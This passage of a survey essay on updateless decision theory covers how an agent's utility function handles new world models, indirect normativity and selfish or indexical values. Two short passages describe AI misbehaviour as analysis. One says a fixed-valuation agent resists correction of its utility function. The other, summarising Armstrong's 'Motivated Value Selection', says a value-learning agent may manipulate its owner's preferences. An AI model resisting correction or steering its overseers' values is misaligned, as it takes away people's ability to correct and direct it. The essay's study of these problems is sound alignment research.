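The third premise is true of the standard design. If the actual world is missing from the list, like the builder's forgotten P4, the agent never has to evaluate that world and so has no crisis over it. An open-minded agent, which adds P4 when it becomes aware of it, can have such a crisis. Its utility function U takes one history from each listed program. After adding P4, the agent needs a value for ⟨E1, E2, E3, E4⟩, but U is defined only for ⟨E1, E2, E3⟩.

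If U is a weighted sum, the agent can keep the old terms and add one for P4, though it still needs a weight and a valuation for the new term. If the worlds interact in U, even the old values are uncertain. Suppose the agent wants to maximise the product of the chocolate in its worlds. It might multiply the old product by the chocolate in P4, in which case the result is zero if P4 has none, whatever happens elsewhere. Or it might add the new chocolate to the old product. Both rules are consistent with its earlier preferences. Starting with a list of every program avoids this problem for computable worlds, but the agent then needs a valuation for all of them.

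### The price of a fixed valuation

An agent with a fixed valuation can't lose a correct goal by translating it badly, and nobody can change what it wants by changing its theory of physics. But it also can't repair a goal that was wrong from the start. If U counts mannequins as people in the program for our world, the agent may learn a great deal of biology without ever changing the count. It will also resist anyone who tries to correct U, because the correction would lead to worse results as judged by its current U.

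Suppose a builder gives two agents the same valuation, which is right with probability p. One agent keeps it, and the other may revise it when its model of the world changes. Revision makes a right valuation wrong with probability r and a wrong one right with probability q, so the second agent ends up with a right valuation with probability p(1 − r) + (1 − p)q. Revision is therefore better if (1 − p)q is greater than pr.

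With r at 0.05 and q at 0.5, the revising agent does only slightly better when p is 0.9 (0.905 against 0.9) but much better when p is 0.5 (0.725 against 0.5). A builder who has read three programs and valued their histories herself might reasonably put p near 0.9, but a figure anywhere near that is hard to justify for a rule that covers every program. But revision needs a method too, and a poor one could have an r much larger than its q.

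Kosoy recognised this cost when Dai objected to building her view of uncomputable worlds permanently into an AI. She answered that human reasoning doesn't rest on well-defined formal assumptions, whereas an AI's apparently will, so some "information loss" seems inevitable when people hand over control to it. She could imagine joining the messy foundations of human thought directly to a more powerful reasoner, but she wasn't sure this made sense.

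Another suggestion would let an updateless agent revise its values. The agent would go back to its earlier preferences as well as its earlier beliefs, and adopt whatever values those preferences recommend. The earlier preferences could include views about how its values should develop. Its proposer admitted that it seems odd for a former self to tell you to change your utility function, but asked whether that was any odder than being told to change your policy. The suggestion would allow repairs that the builder had authorised in general terms. But the earlier preferences would have to apply to worlds that their owner had never thought about, so the builder would still need a way to extend them to those worlds.

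Anchoring the agent to its original ontology would be simpler. The agent could build any model to make predictions, but it could assign value only to things in its original model. A commenter who proposed this added that people seem to do the same.

### How people manage

Dai had already described people this way. We normally think of the world as containing a self, other people and "dumb matter", and our values use the same categories. How much pain someone is in seems to be a label attached to that person, although physics contains no such label. A person can be selfish by treating the object labelled "self" differently from other objects. An AI whose model consisted of particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

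Dai thinks that when people learn physics, they keep their old ontology and values and add rules for consulting physics when it helps them make a prediction. They don't translate their values into physics. An anaesthetist may know a lot about the chemistry of nerves, but she wants the patient not to feel pain, and she never has to decide which movements of particles are pain. Dai calls this approach "rather clever", and it seems to have worked well so far.

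He doubts it can keep working if minds change enough. Suppose a town of 100 people gives every resident an equal vote, and one of them makes 150 running copies of his mind. If each copy is a person, he and his copies have 151 votes against 99. If together they are one person, 150 beings who can think and suffer have no vote of their own. The town's commitment to equality doesn't determine how to count the copies, because until then nobody could copy a mind. Similar difficulties arise if two minds merge.

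Some readers saw no crisis. One said that learning apples are made of atoms had never made it hard to eat them. In a separate exchange about whether anyone has reduced such concepts to physics, Dai pointed out that it usually doesn't matter whether we call a marble apple an apple. But pain appears to be one of the things people's values are about, so we can't leave its borderline cases undecided. When another reader asked for an example of a serious problem in the world today, Dai cited the question of when a fetus or an animal can feel pain. He agreed that most people don't have to face the full problem yet.

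Cases in which people have solved a similar problem are hard to find. Pärnpuu uses loss of faith in God as an example, as LessWrong's wiki had earlier. A devout Christian who stops believing may keep helping the poor and justify it by a theory of the common good. Dai thinks this is a mild crisis at most, since a world of people and objects without gods is very similar to one with them.

A commenter disagreed, arguing that if avoiding God's displeasure outranked everything else, removing that concern would let the considerations the believer had previously ignored decide her choices. Dai doubted that anyone really has such preferences, because religious people often break what they take to be God's commands. He added that a Bayesian who did have them would keep acting as if God existed, since she could never reduce the probability of God's existence to zero.

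Free will is a harder case. Many people's morality seems to assume that choices are something more than physics. When they meet evidence that they are physical systems, some reject it, some change what they mean by free will, and some conclude that nobody has it. The commenter who raised this example asked which of these reactions counts as success. People tend to call the reaction they share successful, and he thought that whichever camp eventually prevails will do so for sociological reasons. So even a complete account of how people revise their values wouldn't show how they should revise them.

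Dai raises the possibility that there is no right way to translate our values into a new description of the world. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so they would accept only a translation that follows from some principle. But evolution put our model of the world together piecemeal, and values that depend on it may have no principled translation. In that case, he suggests, a feeling of nihilism would be legitimate.

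One commenter thought this was backwards. If the only requirement is that the coin-collecting robot should still collect coins in its old surroundings, many translations satisfy it, and adding further requirements needn't eliminate them all. This shows that translations exist, but Dai worried about how to choose one without being arbitrary, which is harder when there are many.

Another objection is that a person's values never become undefined. The world causes her brain to form a picture of it, and her brain turns the picture into a judgement. These two steps lead from the physical world to a judgement, whatever physics turns out to be. If she learns new physics, she finds out how this process works and may want to change it, but on this view her original judgement still holds until she changes the process.

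Dai asked what this process was supposed to be, since it would have to accept any possible state of the world. The reply was that people learn how their judgements depend on the world as they learn physics. This is plausible for a world that contains the person's brain. But in a program with no brains, nobody ever forms a picture of the world, so the process returns no judgement about it. An updateless agent with a complete list of world programs still needs a value for that program's history.

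## Reading the list off human values

Some people who work on UDT think the list of world programs is part of what the agent wants, and so has to come from the people whose values the agent serves. On this view, a builder has things backwards if she treats the list as a description of reality and then attaches values to it, for example by asking what happens in a program without brains and only then what it is worth.

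The idea is that a program's presence on the list, like its weight, reflects how much the agent cares about it. If U is a weighted sum, leaving a program off the list has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, so a missing program may be one that the agent doesn't care about. The builder then needs a method for finding out what people care about.

### Preference as a definition

Nesov gave this view its most exact form in 2010, in a sequel to his work on programs without inputs. He starts with a formal theory, such as arithmetic or set theory, in which the agent proves things. He then adds two symbols, A for the action the agent actually takes and U for the resulting utility. The definition of A is the agent, and Nesov calls the definition of U the agent's preference. Each definition is a set of axioms that determines the symbol's value without stating it.

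The agent chooses by proof as before, now using statements such as "if A is X, then U is Y". For Dai's version of counterfactual mugging, the definition of U could be this:

```
h = 0 if A is "pay", otherwise 100
t = 10,100 if A is "pay", otherwise 100
U = 0.5 × h + 0.5 × t
```

With these weights the agent pays, but with weights of 0.995 and 0.005 it refuses. In Nesov's view, neither definition is a mistake about the world, though one may not be what the builder wanted.

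Nesov calls the outcomes that appear in the statements the agent proves possible worlds. The agent derives them from the definitions of A and U, so nobody has to supply them. It can derive a utility function in the same way. This function is a rule F for which the agent proves that F(A) = U and proves a definite value F(X) for every action X it might take. Two such rules can't disagree about any action, because the agent would then have proved two different results for it.

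The wording of U's definition matters as well as the value it determines. If the agent pays, U is 5,050, but a builder who wrote only "U = 5,050" would have given the agent no reason to pay.

The definition also doesn't have to be a program. Suppose someone wants a beacon to flash forever, and defines U as 1 if the beacon never stops and 0 if it does. As with Demski's button, nobody can compute U by watching. But the agent may be able to prove that on one setting the beacon repeats the same two steps forever, and that on the other it stops after nine flashes. If so, the agent chooses the first setting.

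So Dai's list is one of many ways to write down a preference. This explains what kind of thing the list is, but it gives the builder more to write, because she now needs axioms for U and the construction works equally well with any axioms.

### What a preference is about

Nesov warned that we can't assume beforehand what a preference is about. He had once assumed that any preference could be expressed as a preference about how programs run, and he thought Dai had long assumed the same. The assumption is natural because a preference must eventually determine what the agent's own program does, and it is convenient to treat everything around the agent as programs too.

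By 2010 he had given it up. Someone may care about things that aren't programs, and such a preference is hard to convert into one about programs. Working out what the definition implies may even be undecidable, meaning that no general procedure always gives an answer. Nesov therefore wanted the agent to do this work while making its decisions. Dai's design instead requires the builder to finish the translation before she writes U. Nesov's approach makes the builder's job easier, but the agent may never prove anything useful about what it wants.

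A critic in the same discussion thought that preferences about mathematical abstractions were "bound to end in tears", because they would add the problems of the philosophy of mathematics to those of ethics. He also asked why human goals, which evolved in one reality, should have a single clear extension to all mathematical structures. He expected that there would be a great many decision theories, and that small differences in framing would lead to completely different advice.

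Nesov answered that he too had hoped to avoid these issues by limiting preference to programs, but his work had led him back to the harder problem. As for evolution, he said that a mind can think about much besides the real world, and that what counts is what people ended up caring about. This seems right, but it doesn't meet the worry about uniqueness. If nothing in a person's mind determines how she would value a world without brains, then several definitions fit her equally well and the builder has to pick one. (Nesov himself expected preferences to differ from mind to mind. He hoped for a fairly standard procedure for extracting one from a given agent's program.)

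Writing the definition by hand looks hopeless. Muehlhauser and Helm survey work in moral psychology, neuroeconomics and the psychology of motivation, and conclude that human values are complex and difficult to specify. So the definition will have to refer to people and let them supply the details.

### Asking the creator

The simplest definition of this kind refers to the agent's builder. Under Dai's early rule, for example, the agent returns whatever its builder would have put in a complete table of answers. Its list contains the worlds she would have considered while filling in the table.

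In the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai called this the "exceptionless" algorithm because he wanted a design that never needs a special case. He was led to it by a problem in which two people each build an AI. The AIs face Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, then play one round of the prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's code, and each builder receives her own AI's total score. Dai thought each builder would want her AI to defect, because the builders choose independently. An AI that does what its creator would want would defect without needing an exception, unlike an AI whose decision theory implies cooperating.

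Another participant denied that the builders' choices are independent, arguing that if both ask what the smart choice is, their answers will tend to match. The agent can't settle this dispute, because it inherits its creator's decision theory. Dai conjectured that a creator who uses timeless decision theory would get an AI equivalent to one using that theory, while a causal decision theorist would get an AI that takes one box in Newcomb's problem and betrays its opponent.

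Inherited mistakes can also become permanent. For example, an AI that uses causal decision theory and expects to face Newcomb's problem would want to rewrite itself so that its successor takes one box if the prediction is made after the rewrite, because the new code will then affect the prediction. If the prediction was made before the rewrite, it would want the successor to take both boxes. The successor would not want to change this rule. One commenter described the result as a distorted preference, as if the AI preferred $1,000 to $1 million in problems set before a certain date.

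Another thought it confusing to call this a preference when the agent is plainly losing. If you treat people as sane agents with crazy preferences, he warned, "you end up extracting crazy preferences". This is a serious problem for anyone trying to read a list off a person, because the table mixes the person's values with their errors, and the two have to be separated. Dai suggested approximating a human creator by a selection of decision theories, priors and utility functions, chosen so that the creator would be unlikely to want an exception. But the prior in this approximation already includes the worlds and weights that the builder hoped to get from it.

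The rule must also identify the creator. Suppose Omega tosses its coin before the creator starts work, and she would have written the same code either way. A commenter asked whether the agent should serve the creator in the heads world or the one in the tails world. The choice doesn't matter if both creators have the same beliefs. But if each has seen how the coin fell, their tables differ. If the agent then uses its input to work out which of them made it, it is updating on that input, which an updateless agent is meant to avoid.

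### Letting reflection write the list

A creator's errors would matter less if the definition referred to what she would conclude after long reflection. The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition, under which an AI acts on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. In 2012 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a more formal version, known as indirect normativity. In outline, it works like this:

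1. Record in detail how a particular person's brain behaves.
2. Define the person as the simplest program that reproduces the recordings.
3. Place that program in a simulated environment with an enormous computer and as much time as it wants, and define U as whatever utility function it finally writes down.

The AI doesn't have to run this process. It can reason about the result, as it would about any other constant program.

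For an updateless agent, the result could be a complete U, including its list of world programs and their weights. The person might include every program, weighted by length, or choose something nobody has thought of yet. She could also spend a million years studying histories the builder never had time to read.

Dai's *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009) takes Yudkowsky's proposal as a dramatic illustration of our tendency to think that beliefs can be right or wrong but that values can't, or not to the same degree. An AI that follows the proposal replaces people's false beliefs but treats their values with more respect. Weights on worlds are awkward for such an AI because they can be read as either beliefs or values. Suppose a person gives worlds with a god a weight of 0.9. The AI should revise this weight in light of better information if it is a belief, but leave it alone if it is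 a degree of care, so the two readings lead to different lists.

The definition may also be circular, because it refers to a person who lives in a world. If the AI needs a list of worlds to find her and needs her to write the list, it can't begin. Christiano's version avoids this by defining her as the simplest program that fits some recordings, so nobody has to find her inside a universe. But simplicity depends on the programming language, and the search covers some set of programs, so the builder still has to supply a small weighted list of programs before the reflection starts.

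This small list is only needed to pick out a person, which is easier than what the full list is needed for, but it could still pick out the wrong one. Two programs might both reproduce recordings of a thousand ordinary afternoons but differ on what she would write after ten thousand years with a giant computer. The choice between them would then depend on the starting weights.

Requiring the reflecting person to approve of the starting list may not settle which list to use, because different lists could each lead to a person who endorses the list they started from. A commenter's proposal from 2009 has the same weakness. He suggested that humanity's preference is the one that would belong to an AI written by humanity, if the process of writing it were ideal by that same preference. He thought of this as a fixed point and admitted that he couldn't yet formalize it, but nothing in the proposal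 guarantees that there is only one such point.

In a later exchange with Dai, Kosoy said that an AI should learn its user's prior, but that it needs a starting prior to do so. For this one, she would choose an intuitively appealing measure of description length, and she claimed that different reasonable choices would lead to similar results. That may be true of identifying a person, but it is less reassuring if the starting prior also affects the final weights, since a factor of 128 was enough to reverse the choice in Dai's version of counterfactual mugging.

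An AI that learns its values from a living person can also have a motive to interfere with what it learns. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) considers agents that learn moral facts from their inputs much as they learn ordinary facts. Such an agent takes part in selecting the values it will come to have. For example, suppose an agent scores 10 for making a garden if its owner asks for one, and 2 for producing tidy accounts if she asks for those. It gains by talking her into wanting a garden.

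A reflection defined as a mathematical object seems safer, since there is no living owner for the agent to persuade. But if the reflecting person runs the agent's code to see how it would behave, its answer can affect what she writes, which again gives the agent a motive to persuade.

### "I get the chocolate"

Even a perfect reflection might return indexical values, which depend on who holds them and which Dai's U can't express. Most people, for example, care more about themselves than about others. Suppose a program contains two copies of Anna, one in a left room and one in a right room, and that in history E only the left copy gets chocolate. "I get the chocolate" is then true for the left copy and false for the right one. If getting the chocolate is worth 1 and not getting it is worth 0, U(E) would have to be both 1 and 0, but U assigns each history a single number. U can represent "the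 left copy gets the chocolate" or "at least one copy gets it", but not "I get it".

In *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011), Dai described three ways to design a selfish agent:

- Its utility depends on its own perceptions, as with AIXI.
- It has a fixed utility function over worlds, which includes a detailed description of the agent from the start. This is compatible with UDT.
- Its utility function over worlds changes with experience. It begins by caring about everyone, and with each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same one.

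An agent that values its own perceptions, or that narrows its concern as it learns, refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging and would want to rewrite itself. Using a fixed description of the agent avoids this, but human selfishness can't begin that way, because nobody is born with a detailed description of herself in her brain.

One commenter doubted that counterfactual mugging has a right answer and asked for a better objection to valuing one's own perceptions. Dai replied with a case about copying. Anna is about to be copied, and one of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for herself and two for the other copy. Beforehand, Anna has an even chance of becoming either copy. She expects 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 units if the chooser takes and 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit if the chooser gives, so she wants the chooser to give. After the copying, a selfish chooser gets 1 unit by taking and 0 by giving,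 so she takes. Anna would therefore have liked to turn herself into some other kind of agent before being copied.

The conflict arises because only one copy gets to choose. If both faced the same choice with the same input, they would choose the same way, and each would end up with 2 if they gave and 1 if they didn't, so even a selfish Anna would give. Armstrong (2011) found that a few principles settle many fully specified decision problems involving identical agents, but that this approach fails when the agents aren't identical.

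A commenter on Dai's post thought a person needs only a pointer to herself, not a detailed description. He compared this to a number stored in a computer that gives a position in a file. On a computer with different files, the same number refers to different data. This would explain how a baby could be selfish. But copying Anna also copies the pointer, which then refers to a different person in each room. What it refers to depends on both the history and a position within it. The builder could give U both as inputs, but an updateless agent chooses its policy before it knows its position, so the builder would have to specify how to combine the copies' interests. If she adds them up, neither copy is selfish.

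UDT doesn't require equal concern for all copies. As Dai pointed out in 2023, U may weight some copies more than others, provided the weights never change, whatever the agent observes. Suppose U gives pleasure a weight of 0.7 in the left copy and 0.3 in the right. If the left copy is the chooser, taking one unit is worth 0.7 and giving the other copy two is worth 0.6, so she takes. If the right copy is the chooser, taking is worth 0.3 and giving is worth 1.4, so she gives. Both copies agree that the left one matters more, whereas two selfish people would each favour themselves.

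Dai saw several things that a person with changing, selfish values might do. She could freeze her values as they are now. She could decide that it was a mistake to let observations change her values, and rewind them to an earlier state. Or she could keep her "irrational" decision theory, perhaps because she values having one that isn't too alien. Suppose the left copy can always have one unit for herself or give two units to someone else. These are her choices:

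| What she does about her values | Gives to the right copy? | Gives to a stranger? | Gives to a copy made of her later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Froze them before the copying | Yes | No | Yes |
| Freezes them after the copying | No | No | Yes |
| Rewinds them to before her first observation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lets them keep changing | No | No | No |

In the last column, the later copying has already happened when she chooses. Someone who freezes her values gets a fixed utility function that UDT can use, but its content depends on when she freezes them. Rewinding all the way doesn't depend on a date, but as Dai observes, it leaves her no longer selfish at all, so a builder who reads the list off human values this way discards one of their most obvious features.

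Some people think agents should give up this kind of selfishness. One commenter asked how Anna could coherently want each future copy to care only about itself. Whatever she wants to happen to the chocolate, she should want both copies to want it too, unless she cares more about how her copies make decisions than about what happens to them. Another participant thought an agent might care more about that, by valuing its own selfishness or the existence of selfish agents. In a similar case, someone imagined a selfish person who agrees that she should have made a binding promise beforehand, but says that because she didn't, she has no reason to give now. He wasn't sure how to answer her.

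Selfishness may not be a value. A reader of Dai's post suggested that people may instead act on an unstated false belief that other people's experiences aren't as real as their own. In that case, an idealised reflection would remove selfishness as an error. The same reader doubted that neuroscience alone could tell us whether people are egoists or altruists with a false belief, because deciding which evidence would count is partly a moral judgement. If the reader is right, the people who design the reflection have to make that judgement before it starts.

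### Dai's later assessments

In 2023 Dai listed seven problems that UDT had brought to light or left open, and put indexical values first. He wrote that UDT "solves" this problem only by assuming it away, since the form of its utility function can't express such values. People seem to have them, and he didn't know what to do about it. He also thought it unsatisfactory to tell selfish people to use causal decision theory, because they would want to abandon it as soon as they could modify themselves.

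Another problem on his list concerns anthropic reasoning, which is reasoning about one's own place among the observers who might exist. Suppose a fair coin produces one copy of Anna on heads and two on tails. Each copy can pay $0.60 for a ticket that returns $1 if the coin landed tails. If Anna adds up the copies' gains, a policy of buying is worth 0.5 × (−0.60) + 0.5 × 0.80 = $0.10. If she averages them, it is worth 0.5 × (−0.60) + 0.5 × 0.40 = −$0.10. In UDT, the choice between adding and averaging is a matter of preference, though people often treat it as a dispute about the probability of tails. Dai asked whether UDT is correct about this and where such preferences are supposed to come from.

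He knew of no definitive solution to any of the seven problems and thought most were wide open. By then he had mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress.

Kosoy disagreed that they were so open. Infra-Bayesian physicalism allows agents that care only about their own observations, though copies of such an agent value one another equally. She compared indexical selfishness to the inconsistency of preferring $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30. In her view, both are conflicts between versions of one person, which a rational agent should resolve by negotiating with itself. She also thought a prior has to be somewhat subjective, and asked what was still missing.

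Dai had already said that he would find a subjective or arbitrary prior "pretty unsatisfying", and that in his experience, philosophical approaches that look close to a solution usually run into new problems. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (Dai, 2025) lists problems he had tried to make clearer to others, and includes UDT, Solomonoff induction and Coherent Extrapolated Volition among specific ideas that have problems.
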